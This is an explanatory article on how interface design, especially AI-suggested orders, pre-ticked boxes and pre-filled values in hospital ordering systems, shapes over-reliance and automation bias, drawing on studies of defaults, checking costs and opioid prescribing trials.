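# Over-reliance on AI-suggested actions and how interface design shapes it

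## What suggested actions and over-reliance are

Software increasingly suggests actions that a person only has to approve. Over-reliance occurs when the person approves a wrong or unnecessary action that they should have rejected. Researchers first studied the problem in aviation, long before modern AI, but most of the measured evidence on suggested actions comes from medicine, where computers log every test and prescription.

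In a typical case, a doctor finishes an outpatient visit and finds three blood tests already prepared on the screen, each needing one click. Software picked them out of a recording of the conversation. The doctor asked for two of them. The third came up only as something to try if the patient's tiredness continued, but the software listed it with the others. The doctor can approve all three in a couple of seconds, but has to notice that the third shouldn't be there in order to drop it.

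The patient is invented, but the software is a real Epic product. Epic's *AI for Clinicians* describes a function that finds the orders discussed in a visit and queues them for the clinician to verify, edit and sign. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live* dates its release to February 2026. Epic sells hospital record systems and had more than 42% of the American acute care hospital market in 2024, according to figures that Healthcare Dive cites.

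Microsoft's *Manage orders*, the documentation for a rival assistant called Dragon Copilot, describes how the software searches the transcript of a visit for spoken instructions and puts each one in its own numbered row. In the basic version, the rows are only text, which the clinician can copy or use as search terms. If the hospital turns on another feature, its record system matches each row to one or more real orders and lists them for the clinician to place. Microsoft advises clinicians to say clearly aloud that they intend to place an order. Because these suggestions start from the clinician's own words, they are a milder case of suggested action than software that proposes a test nobody had mentioned.

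A *suggested action* is a specific act, such as an order or a drafted reply, that software prepares and a person can accept, change or reject. *Uptake* is the share of suggested actions that people carry out, with or without changes. Information ("potassium is high") and predictions ("a 12% chance of readmission") are not suggested actions, because they leave the person to work out what to do. *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, a doctoral thesis by Goddard (2012), cites 2001 work by Sarter suggesting that imperfect automation misleads people less when it displays the state of things than when it issues a command. A command removes a step of the decision, and people short of time may rely on it too much.

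### Ordering on a screen

Almost everything done to a hospital patient requires an order, an instruction from a clinician to a laboratory, a pharmacy or another department. Ordering on paper is slow. The trial protocol *Electronic Laboratory Medicine ordering with evidence-based Order sets in primary care* describes general practitioners who tick boxes beside the tests they want, add the patient's details by hand and send the form to the laboratory in a plastic bag with the blood tubes.

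*Electronic ordering*, known in the literature as computerized provider order entry, moves this onto a screen. The clinician opens the patient's electronic health record (the file of notes, results and prescriptions), searches for a test or drug, fills in the details and signs. The order goes straight to whoever must carry it out. PSNet's *Computerized Provider Order Entry* (2019), a primer on patient safety, cites a meta-analysis in which electronic ordering cut the likelihood of a prescribing error by 48% compared with paper. It also cites a study in which problems with the ordering system accounted for almost half of the prescribing errors that remained.

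Most ordering systems include *clinical decision support*, software that gives clinicians advice, reminders or warnings about a particular patient. It may fill in a usual dose, warn of an allergy, or point out that a hip-replacement patient has no prescription to prevent blood clots. Some warnings are *hard stops*, which block the order until the clinician meets a requirement.

Two other features let a clinician order many things at once. An *order set* is a prepared list of orders for one condition or situation, shown together on one screen. *Electronic Health Record–Based Decision-Making Support in Inpatient Diabetes Management* gives the example of a set for insulin treatment in hospital, which helps the clinician order a complete regimen in line with current guidelines. A *test panel* is a group of tests ordered with a single click, such as the basic metabolic panel, which includes sodium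 and glucose.

### From a menu item to a finished draft

Suggested actions differ in how much they leave for the person to do. A menu item leaves nearly everything to the clinician, who has to look for it, choose it and complete it. An *active choice* removes the need to look, but has no pre-selected answer, so the person must pick one to continue. The review *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* describes a trial by Patel and colleagues in which doctors received a list of patients eligible for a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, and had to select whether to prescribe it.

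A *default* is a value or choice that takes effect unless the person changes it, such as a pre-ticked box or a pre-filled dose. *The impact of computerised physician order entry and clinical decision support*, a study based on interviews in hospitals, describes systems that propose a complete order as soon as the doctor selects a drug, and doctors who then accept it without meaning to.

At the far end is the order or message that AI has written in full, which leaves the user the least to do. Even a pre-ticked box, which needs no click of its own, is in a form that someone opened after deciding to order something. A doctor may not have started an AI-prepared order at all, and only has to read and sign it. Healthcare Dive reports that Epic requires clinicians to review suggested orders before placing them, but only the signature leaves a trace, and it looks the same whether or not the clinician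 read the order.

### Too much reliance and too little

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats *over-reliance* as a behavior in which a person adopts a wrong output or delegates a decision they should have kept. Its example is a programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security hole despite having the expertise to do otherwise. Trust is a state of mind, separate from this behavior. People can rely on a system they don't much trust because they are in a hurry, and the effort of checking explains much of this reliance.

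*Under-reliance* is the opposite failure, in which someone rejects or ignores a correct suggestion. It can follow from overconfidence or from seeing the machine make a mistake.

Many cases of over-reliance come from *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated system's advice instead of checking for oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the standard definition from Mosier and colleagues, who describe automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They distinguish two kinds of resulting error. In a commission error, the person follows bad advice. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the system failed to flag it. The doctor with three prepared tests could make either error, by ordering an unsuitable test from the list or by overlooking a fourth test that the patient needs.

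Crossing the quality of the suggestion with the person's response gives four outcomes.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Suggestion is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Suggestion is wrong or unnecessary** | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

A high acceptance rate alone doesn't establish whether people rely on the software too much, because it counts accepted suggestions whether they were right or wrong. Suppose two clinics each receive 100 suggestions, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. The first clinic accepts the 90 right ones and rejects the 10 wrong ones. The second accepts 80 of the right ones and all 10 of the wrong ones. Both have an acceptance rate of 90%, but the second has caught none of the software's errors and rejected 10 good suggestions. This problem gets worse as the software improves, because wrong suggestions make up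 a smaller share of the total.

To measure over-reliance, experimenters plant errors and look separately at the cases where the AI was right and where it was wrong. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82% and 46% correctly. An error rate of 12 in 40 would be high for a real product, so the result is better evidence that expertise gives incomplete protection than an estimate of how often radiologists make these mistakes at work.

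### Measuring the influence of a suggestion

Accepting a wrong suggestion doesn't necessarily show over-reliance, because the person might have made the same mistake alone. In the medical literature, *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) searched 13,821 papers from several fields and found 74 that met its criteria. It noted that most research showed decision support improved performance overall, but often overlooked the new errors that the support introduced.

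Goddard's thesis pools four of the healthcare experiments, three of them on reading electrocardiograms, the traces of the heart's electrical activity. Participants shown erroneous computer output made the wrong decision in 54% of cases, compared with 42% for those without it. Goddard estimates that bad advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%, with a confidence interval from 11% to 44%. On these figures, more than three-quarters of the errors in the advised group would have happened anyway, so counting all of them as over-reliance would greatly exaggerate the harm.

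A cleaner method is to ask people for an answer before showing them the advice and again afterwards. Goddard found that in four studies with this design, people switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. People also switched from wrong answers to right ones. In one of the four studies, by Westbrook, the share of correct answers rose from 29% to 50%, even though 7% of cases went from right to wrong. A hospital deciding whether to buy such a system would want to know both how often people switch from right to wrong and how much the overall share of correct answers changes.

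Ibrahim and colleagues describe two general measures that compare people's answers before and after they see the AI's. The *switch fraction* is how often people abandon their first answer for the AI's. *Weight of advice* applies to numerical answers, and is the distance between a person's first and final answers divided by the distance between the first answer and the advice. A doctor who would have given 10 units of insulin but settles on 14 after seeing a suggestion of 20 has moved 4 of a possible 10 units, for a weight of 0.4. Neither measure shows whether the change was wise, because judging that requires knowing the right answer.

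Reliance on drafted text is harder to measure. A person may keep a draft's first paragraph, rewrite the second and absorb its tone throughout, without ever making a single decision to accept or reject it. Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring how heavily people edit a draft and whether they check its sources. Their bolder proposal is to judge reliance by its results, so that over-reliance would mean relying on the AI and not getting the outcome one wanted. This works for code that either runs or doesn't, but less well for medicine, where a bad outcome can follow a sensible test and a pointless test usually does no visible harm.

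Reusing a draft is not an error. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) gave 47 people two writing tasks and compared the results with AI suggestions. Those who saw a fully written suggestion produced text closer to it. But the researchers had vetted every suggestion for accuracy, so the experiment did not test whether people would follow bad advice. They call the behavior they measured "adoption" and use "overreliance" for the broader concern.

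Measuring over-reliance by planting errors, or by comparing people's answers before and after they see the AI's suggestion, requires an experiment. A hospital that wants to know how a new screen has affected its doctors usually has only a cruder measure available.

### What a count of orders leaves out

*Ordering volume* is the number of orders per patient, visit or period. It is a convenient measure because the ordering system already records it. If a hospital removes a pre-ticked box for a test and orders for that test halve within a week, with nothing else having changed, the box was probably causing many of the orders. Ordering volume shows this more directly than a questionnaire could.

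The number of tests ordered is a poor guide to whether the orders were appropriate. Extra tests may be waste, or they may be care that patients had been missing. Zhi, Ding and colleagues (2013), in *The Landscape of Inappropriate Laboratory Testing*, pooled 42 studies covering 1.6 million orders. On average, 20.6% of the tests that doctors ordered were not indicated, meaning that the patient's condition gave no good reason for them. But doctors also failed to order 44.8% of the tests that *were* indicated. The second figure rests on far fewer measurements (18, against 114) and the two cover different tests, so they support only a rough comparison. As an illustration, a clinic with exactly these rates that now orders 100 tests would order about 144 if it dropped every test that was not indicated and ordered every test that was.

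Hofmann (2025), in *Addressing the overuse-underuse paradox in healthcare*, argues that health systems provide too much low-value care while failing to provide effective care that patients need. AI suggestions look similar. TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* reports on a study in which AI care plans contained more tests than the doctors' plans, but nearly a fifth of the AI plans included guideline-supported care that the doctor had left out.

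To tell waste from missed care, researchers have to go through patients' records and judge each order, which is slow, and many skip it. Zhi and colleagues rejected 452 of 493 candidate studies, most often because the investigators had never defined or calculated inappropriate testing. Most of those investigators had only counted tests. Even a careful audit's result depends on its standard. When auditors required a clear reason for each test, 44% of orders failed, compared with 12% when they required only that there be no reason against it.

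## Why people take the action that costs least effort

People tend to accept a suggested action when accepting is easier than doing anything else. That sounds like one explanation, but it covers several. Suppose a hospital's ordering screen starts to show a pre-filled insulin dose of 20 units, and more doctors than before prescribe 20 units. At least five things could be going on:

- Accepting 20 units takes one click, while entering another dose takes several steps.
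- Doctors read the 20 as a recommendation from the hospital.
- Doctors never get round to deciding on a dose, so the 20 stays. This is inertia.
- Doctors do choose a dose themselves, but they start from 20 and don't move far enough away from it. Psychologists call this *anchoring*.
- Doctors realize that 20 might be wrong for this patient, but checking would take more effort than they want to spend.

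A hospital that wants to change the result needs to know which of these reasons applies. An extra click might deter a doctor who wants to save steps, but it would do little about one who thinks the hospital recommends 20 units.

### Fewer steps

Evidence from online shopping suggests that people buy more when buying takes fewer steps. In 1997 Amazon introduced 1-Click ordering, which stores payment and delivery details so that customers can buy with a single click. Unal and Park (2021), in *Fewer Clicks, More Purchases*, studied an Asian retailer that added the same feature in January 2017. They matched 977 customers who signed up with similar customers who didn't, and estimated that signing up raised a customer's spending by 17.4% over the next 12 months. Customers who signed up ordered 5.1% more often and bought 6.2% more items per order. The final version of the paper uses data from a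 slightly longer period, and an article about it by Lee (2023) puts the average increase in spending at 28.5%.

Neither figure comes from a randomized experiment. Someone who expects to shop a lot has more reason to sign up, and matching customers on their past behavior can't fully correct for that. The saved clicks also seem to have had their effect indirectly. Unal and Park found that customers who signed up visited the website 18.5% more often and bought from a wider range of categories, but found only limited evidence of impulse buying. A quick ordering screen doesn't bring doctors more patients, so there is no reason to expect the same percentages in a clinic.

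A randomized experiment on AI suggestions shows the effect of an extra step more directly. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and participants had to say whether it was correct. Half could reject a wrong figure with one click, while the others also had to enter the right one.

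The people who had to enter a figure rejected fewer suggestions and let more errors through. The researchers call this a weak tendency. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to reject anything. Whether that does harm depends on how often the suggestions are wrong.

In ordering, a simple formula gives the effect of offering items:

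extra orders per visit = *k*(*a* − *b*)

Here *k* is the number of items the software offers, *a* is the share of them doctors order when the software offers them, and *b* is the share doctors would order anyway. Suppose the software offers 5 tests at each visit, and doctors order 30% of them but would have ordered 10% without the prompt. That is 5 × (0.30 − 0.10) = 1 extra order per visit, or 20 a day for a doctor who sees 20 patients. These doctors turn down 70% of what the software offers, so they could fairly call themselves selective while ordering three times as many of these tests as they would without the prompt.

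The formula assumes that the suggested orders don't displace any others. If a doctor accepts a suggested thyroid test and then skips a different test she would otherwise have ordered, the true increase is smaller than the formula gives. Unal and Park checked for a similar effect in shopping, where customers merely move their spending from the retailer's physical stores to its website, and found no evidence of it. The value of *b* is also hard to measure, because once the software offers a test at every visit, nobody can see how often doctors would have ordered it unprompted. The hospital therefore needs either records from before the change or a comparison group.

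### Why defaults stick

A default takes effect without even a single click. Researchers have tested defaults on doctors, but most evidence on defaults comes from other choices, such as savings, organ donation and shopping. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. Each compared an opt-out design, where the option applies unless the person refuses it, with an opt-in design, where the person has to ask for it. In the studies of yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised the share of people who ended up with it by an average of 27 percentage points. Across all the studies, the effect was 0.68 standard deviations, which is large for this kind of research.

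The effect varied widely from study to study. Of the 58 results, 46 showed a clear positive effect, ten showed no clear effect and two showed an effect in the opposite direction. Real differences between the studies, rather than chance, accounted for about 98% of the spread. A new default could therefore easily shift choices by less than the average of 27 points.

Researchers dispute how far to trust average effects pooled from published studies, because journals publish striking results more readily than null ones, which can exaggerate the average. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues pooled studies of *nudges*, which are changes in how a choice is presented that leave every option open, and reported a small to medium average effect. Maier and colleagues replied the same year that no evidence of an average effect remained after they corrected for publication bias.

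That argument is about many kinds of nudges, not just defaults, so it doesn't show that defaults fail. Jachimowicz and colleagues ran their own tests for publication bias on the default studies. One suggested that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing, and adding estimates for them raised the average effect from 0.68 to 0.80. Another found no significant sign of bias. The researchers warn that such tests are unreliable when results vary this widely between studies. Better evidence that defaults work comes from some large individual experiments, which found effects far too large to be due to chance.

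Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) designed one of those experiments to find out why defaults work. In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, they worked with a large private company in Afghanistan that was introducing a savings account for its staff. According to an earlier draft, they randomly assigned 949 employees to different versions of the account. Employees whose default was to save 5% of their salary were 40 percentage points more likely to contribute than those whose default was zero. To get the same result with money, the employer would have had to add 50 cents for every dollar saved.

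Blumenstock and colleagues ran further experiments with the same employees and concluded that most of the effect arose because thinking through different savings plans is tiring and because people give too much weight to immediate burdens compared with later benefits. On this account, people are mostly avoiding the effort of deciding. A design that makes it quicker to change a dose will not help much if the hard part is working out what the dose should be.

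#### Recommendation or inertia

A default can also work as advice. Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate each study on three possible causes of the default's effect: whether people would see the default as a recommendation, whether they would see it as the status quo, and whether it saved them effort. Defaults had larger effects when they looked like a recommendation or like the status quo. The effort rating was unrelated to the size of the effect.

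Effort may still matter, since the ratings were rough and the studies hardly varied how difficult it was to opt out. Outside the laboratory, that difficulty varies a great deal. For example, Chile used to let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarized statement.

Better evidence for the recommendation account comes from a study by Tannenbaum and colleagues that Jachimowicz and colleagues cite, in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had set them. Leaving a box ticked takes no more effort for people who are distrustful, so if distrust weakens the default, some people who accept defaults must be treating them as advice. This can be sensible. A new doctor who accepts the hospital's usual dose may be relying on people who know more than she does. But treating a default as advice is a problem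 when nobody chose it carefully.

Inertia leads people to stay with the default even when it is bad for them. In *The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects*, Brot-Goldberg, Layton and colleagues (2023) studied Medicare Part D, the US public program that covers prescription drugs for older people. An earlier version of the paper reports that when the program changed low-income members' default plan from one year to the next, 96% went along with the change. Because some members received their default plan at random, the researchers could compare people whose default suited them with people whose default didn't.

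Brot-Goldberg and colleagues found that people tended to stay passive even when the default plan would substantially reduce the drugs they took. The members who did make an active choice were probably not an unusually attentive group. Random and temporary events seem to have prompted them to act that year. If the same is true of doctors, a hospital can't rely on a few careful doctors to always catch a bad default.

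Time pressure matters too. *The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) challenges the common description of defaults as almost a law of behavior. In four experiments, backed by four pilot studies, defaults had a larger advantage when people had little time to decide, and a trivial advantage or none when they had more. Medicare members had far longer than anyone in a laboratory and still did nothing, so extra time probably helps only when people are already looking at the choice. A doctor signing orders between patients is looking at the choice but has very little time.

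### Anchoring on a shown value

Anchoring differs from the other causes because it affects people who change the suggested value. A doctor who planned to give 10 units of insulin but enters 14 after seeing a suggestion of 20 has typed in her own dose, so she has neither saved a step nor kept the default. A record of accepted and rejected suggestions would list this as a rejection, even though the suggestion raised the dose by 40%.

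Moving toward a suggestion can be the right choice. If the software is usually right about insulin, the doctor should move some way toward 20. An experiment that uses sensible advice can't separate anchoring from reasonable learning, so researchers have to test whether people's answers also move toward a number they know is meaningless. Beck and colleagues cite work by Rastogi and colleagues in which anchoring on AI advice grew stronger when people had less time, so the time pressure that favors defaults may also favor anchoring.

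First impressions of the software may matter less than one would expect. Beck and colleagues set the AI's first three figures to be either all right or all wrong, and this made no meaningful difference to how people judged the next seven.

### When checking is worth the effort

The remaining cause is the effort of checking. A person gains by checking a suggestion when

*q* × *p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the suggestion is wrong, *q* is the chance that checking catches the error, *L* is the loss if the person acts on the error, and *c* is the cost of checking. The left side is the loss that a check prevents on average. The rule works in any unit as long as *L* and *c* use the same one, and minutes are convenient.

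Suppose 5% of the orders an AI suggests to a doctor are wrong, a check catches 80% of the errors, and each check takes 1 minute. If a wrong order gets through, the doctor later spends 20 minutes fixing it. Each check then saves her an average of 0.8 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.8 minutes, which is less than the minute it takes, so a doctor who counts only her own time should sign without checking.

The patient may also have to come back for another blood test, worry about a false alarm or take the wrong drug. If including these harms raises the total loss, *L*, to the equivalent of 200 minutes, checking saves 0.8 × 0.05 × 200 = 8 minutes, eight times as long as the check takes. The software, the doctor and the error rate are the same as before, but checking is now worthwhile because the calculation includes the patient's loss. It becomes worthwhile once *L* passes 25 minutes.

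Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, build a fuller model on the same idea. They calculate separately what is best for a worker and for the institution that employs the worker. In their numerical example, getting a task right instead of wrong is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, and the worker's effort counts only 30% as much for the institution as for the worker. The institution therefore wants more checking than the worker has reason to do. A worker can over-rely on AI without any bias or misunderstanding.

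Unlike the simple rule, their model accounts for the fact that catching an error only helps if the worker can then get the task right. It also predicts that a small difference in how well two workers spot errors can lead one to check the AI's output while the other accepts everything. An average checking rate for a hospital department could hide this split.

The value of *q* depends heavily on the type of error. In the emissions experiment, Beck and colleagues found that people caught 82% of misspelled or invented figures but only 31% of errors that they could recognize only by understanding what counts as an emission. At those rates, with a loss of 30 minutes in the example above, checking for misspelled or invented figures would save 1.2 minutes on average, which is worth the minute the check takes. Checking for the subtler errors would save less than half a minute, so it would not be worth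 the time.

A better AI may not reduce the number of errors that get through. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who chooses how long to spend checking an AI's draft. As the AI improves, a sensible worker spends less time on each check and so misses a larger share of the errors that remain. In the model, this exactly offsets the AI's improvement, so the work gets faster but the same number of errors get through, until the AI is so reliable that checking is no longer worthwhile. In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes on average to find, 10 minutes to fix and 600 minutes to deal with if it gets through. Checking stops being worthwhile when fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error.

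### Whether people follow the rule

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people weigh costs and benefits in this way. Across five studies, 731 people recruited online worked out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and in most of the studies it was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests.

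The researchers first varied the size of the maze. When people saw only the suggested exit, they over-relied on the AI more in medium mazes than in small ones, as the rule predicts, because a bigger maze takes longer to check. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed route drawn on the maze, so that a mistake showed up as a line running through a wall. Seeing the route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which had 50 squares on each side, but made no clear difference in the small and medium ones.

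The form of the explanation also mattered. Written directions ("left, up, right") did no better than no explanation, presumably because following them through the maze was nearly as much work as solving it. In the version that was easiest to check, the line turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall. Nobody in that group accepted a wrong exit, but the group had only 15 people.

The fourth study paid 114 people either 1 cent or 50 cents for each maze they got right, and they over-relied less when the payment was higher. In the fifth, 76 people could give up part of their pay to see an explanation. They gave up more for a drawn route in medium mazes than in small ones, and more for a drawn route than for written directions.

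The maze results are good evidence that over-reliance is partly a choice, and that easier checks and higher stakes both reduce it. But a maze is an unusually favorable case. Anyone who traces the route can be certain of the answer, whereas a doctor who spends five minutes on a patient's record may still not know whether a test is necessary. Mistakes in a maze also harm nobody, and some participants enjoyed solving them.

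Paying people for accuracy has not always helped. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, but the offer made no meaningful difference. The bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach. Or participants may already have been trying their best, in which case the problem was a low *q*, which no payment would have fixed.

People can also badly misjudge *p*. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong, and participants could always decline to answer. In the first of five experiments, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, while those who could ask the AI declined 6%.

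Saving effort doesn't explain very well why people declined fewer questions when they had access to the AI, because asking it took an extra step and declining didn't. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared on the screen without people asking for it, and the share of questions they declined still fell from 35% to 1%.

The researchers also paid people 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one, but took nothing away for declining. In the first experiment with these payments, people with access to the AI asked it a little less often and got more answers right, but only 17% of their answers were correct and they declined just 2% of the questions. They lost more than 6 cents per question on average, and would have done better to decline every time. The payments gave them a reason to be careful, but they didn't realize how often the AI was wrong, and their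 confidence was still about twice that of people without AI.

People would normally learn how accurate an AI is from experience, but according to *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), they find out only when they check its answers. Using the answers unchecked gives them a vaguer and more favorable impression. Someone who stops checking because the AI seems reliable therefore loses the means of finding out if it isn't.

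Lijo estimates how much time such a mistake wastes. With the same figures as before, a worker who thinks the AI makes a tenth of the errors it really does saves about 12 minutes per task, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once someone has dealt with the extra errors. A worker who overestimates the errors tenfold loses only about 7 minutes. Trusting the software too little therefore wastes much less time than trusting it too much, at least when errors take this long to deal with. Before a worker could stop checking with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.85%, someone would have to check 352 drafts in a row and find no errors.

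## Pre-filled values and pre-ticked boxes

A hospital can switch a default on and later switch it off, so the effect of a default is easier to isolate than most influences on a doctor. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records* (Raban, Gates and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 18 studies of changes to hospital ordering screens that steer clinicians without a pop-up warning. In one study, doctors ordering a transfusion of platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot, could also order a blood test to count the patient's platelets afterwards. The hospital pre-ticked this test and later removed the tick. Doctors ordered the test with 7% of transfusions before the hospital pre-ticked it, 59.4% while the tick was there and 7.5% after the hospital removed it.

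### How a default gets into an order

*Default settings of computerized physician order entry system order sets* (Olson, Hollenbeak and colleagues, 2015) describes the platelet study, which took place at Penn State's medical center in Hershey. Doctors there ordered transfusions through an order set that listed the transfusion and the follow-up test on separate lines. Doctors who wanted the test had to select it when it was "optional", and those who didn't want it had to deselect it when it was "preselected". Adding and removing the test took about the same effort, so the difference that mattered was whether the test was ordered if the doctor did nothing.

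Pre-filled numbers work differently, because a prescription usually can't go out without a quantity. *Reduction in Hospital System Opioid Prescribing for Acute Pain* (Slovis, Riggio and colleagues, 2021) describes a form for tablets with four fields: the dose, how often to take it, the number of days and the total number of tablets. Prescribers originally had to complete every field except the number of days. A prescriber has to type a number in a blank quantity field but can leave a pre-filled 20 unchanged. Someone who wants 8 has to notice the 20 and replace it.

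Lord, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults*, studied a Memphis emergency department that had set a default of 20 painkiller tablets to speed up prescribing. Whoever chose that number may not have had any particular patient in mind. In George (2020), *Opioid Rx Drop When Default EMR Settings Change*, the emergency physician Kit Delgado describes a national survey in which 10% of emergency departments had a default of 30 tablets, which Delgado considered far too high.

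### Why switching back is good evidence

If a hospital pre-ticks a test and orders for it rise the next month, the tick may be the cause, but so may new trainees, sicker patients or a change in guidelines. A simple before-and-after comparison can't separate these. For another cause to explain the platelet results at Hershey, it would have to have started when the tick was added and ended when it was removed about three months later. The return to 7.5% also suggests that the doctors hadn't come to see the test as good practice. If they had, many would have kept ordering it.

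Raban and colleagues describe the reversal as a deliberate check on the default's effect, but Olson and colleagues attribute it to complaints from clinicians. The clinicians had said that the extra tests meant too many blood draws from central lines (tubes that run into a large vein), and that this would cause infections, especially in cancer patients. The complaints may themselves have discouraged some orders, but it would be quite a coincidence if they had brought the rate back almost exactly to where it started.

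Olson and colleagues counted a test only if the doctor ordered it within five minutes of the transfusion. They left out platelet counts ordered later that day, so the study can't show how many more counts patients had in total. The complaints about blood draws suggest at least some of the tests were additional.

Olson and colleagues conclude that doctors followed the order set with little thought. That seems a bit strong, since about 41% of transfusions went ahead without the test even when the box was pre-ticked. Trainees also entered most of the hospital's orders for blood products, and the researchers acknowledge that doctors with more settled habits might question a default more often.

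### Other defaults in hospitals

Raban and colleagues found nine changes to defaults in eight studies. All nine moved orders in the direction the hospital wanted, often by a lot. The table lists five of them, with the share of patients or transfusions that had the order.

| Change to the default | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Platelet count pre-ticked after a platelet transfusion | 7.0% | 59.4% |
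| Red-cell test pre-ticked after a red-cell transfusion | 8.3% | 57.5% |
| Antiseptic mouthwash made automatic in intensive care | 55.3% | 90.4% |
| Breathing test pre-ticked for asthma admissions | 18.8% | 55.9% |
| Default for continuous heart monitoring removed | 79.1% | 21.3% |

The quality of the evidence is much less impressive. Raban and colleagues rated only one of the 18 studies at low risk of bias, meaning that its design was unlikely to give a misleading answer. That study added a pharmacist's comment to a laboratory result and did not test defaults. They rated six studies at moderate risk and six at serious risk, and the other five gave too little information to judge. None of the nine default changes was tested in a randomized trial. The only randomized trial in the review tested whether displaying prices would reduce laboratory tests, and found no overall change. Publication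 bias may also help explain the perfect record.

The review counted a change in the intended direction as a success, so the pre-ticked platelet count qualified as an improvement even though the hospital undid it for fear of infections. The nine results are good evidence that defaults change what doctors order, but much weaker evidence that patients received better care.

Early improvements can also disappear, so a before-and-after result from one or two sites needs a proper trial. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* reviews six additions to a record system that encouraged doctors to follow guidelines for older people with diabetes, for instance by listing the recommended drugs first. Adherence improved by about 5 percentage points in a pilot at two clinics, but the randomized trial that followed found no effect. This doesn't show that defaults fail, because moving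 a drug up a list is a weaker intervention than pre-ticking it.

### Randomized trials of opioid quantities

Some of the best trials of defaults concern opioids, strong painkillers such as oxycodone. Patients often don't finish their tablets, and the leftovers can lead to misuse and overdose, so several American hospitals have lowered the default number of tablets on their prescription forms.

*Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* (Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues, 2021) describes a cluster randomized trial, which assigns whole sites instead of individual doctors. The trial covered 32 primary care sites and 4 emergency departments in a health system in the Bronx, New York. At half of the sites, every new prescription for the common short-acting opioids defaulted to 10 tablets. The others kept their existing settings, usually 30 tablets or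 a blank field. The researchers analyzed 21,331 prescriptions, one for each patient.

At the sites with the new default, the share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer rose by almost 16 percentage points, from 38.3% to 54.1%. The share also rose at the other sites, from 28.4% to 36.0%, with no change to the form. After subtracting this trend and adjusting for differences between sites, doctors and patients, the estimated effect of the default was 7.6 points. The average prescription fell by 2.1 tablets. About half of the rise would have happened without the default, so opioid studies from the same years that had no comparison group call for caution.

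Montoy, Coralic and colleagues compared several default tablet counts for opioid prescriptions in two California emergency departments (*Association of Default Electronic Medical Record Settings With Health Care Professional Patterns*, 2020). According to George, the default was originally 20 tablets at UCSF Medical Center and 12 at Highland. Over five four-week blocks, the researchers randomly set the default for each of three opioids to 5, 10, 15 or blank, without telling the staff.

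The study's 4,320 prescriptions include some from the eight weeks before and the eight weeks after the experiment. Healio's *Default EMR settings improve opioid prescribing practices* (2020) reports that clinicians prescribed 0.19 more tablets for each extra tablet in the default. HCPLive's *Altering EHR Settings Reduces Amount of Prescribed Opioids* (2020) adds that the estimate fell to 0.08 in a model that included other factors. Lowering the default from 20 tablets to 10 would cut the average prescription by about 2 tablets if the effect is 0.19, but by less than 1 if it is 0.08.

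An average of 0.19 could arise if every clinician moved about a fifth of the way from their own number toward the default, which would be anchoring. It could also arise if about a fifth of them accepted the default unchanged and the rest ignored it.

Montoy and colleagues also compared the settings in pairs. Healio reports that eight of the 15 comparisons showed fewer tablets with the lower default and six showed no difference. In the remaining one, clinicians prescribed 1.4 more tablets with a default of 10 than with a default of 12. This unexpected result may reflect differences between the two hospitals or the two periods, because the default of 12 was Highland's own setting and applied only before and after the randomized blocks. The same problem affects every comparison that involves a default of 12 or 20, so only six of the 15 compare settings that the researchers assigned at random.

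### A low default can also do harm

A default of 10 tablets can raise small prescriptions as well as lower large ones. Suppose clinicians move a fifth of the way toward the default. A patient with a mild sprain who would have received 5 tablets now gets 6, and one with a bad fracture who would have received 25 gets 22. The average falls by only 1 tablet, but the patient with the sprain has more left over and the one with the fracture may run out.

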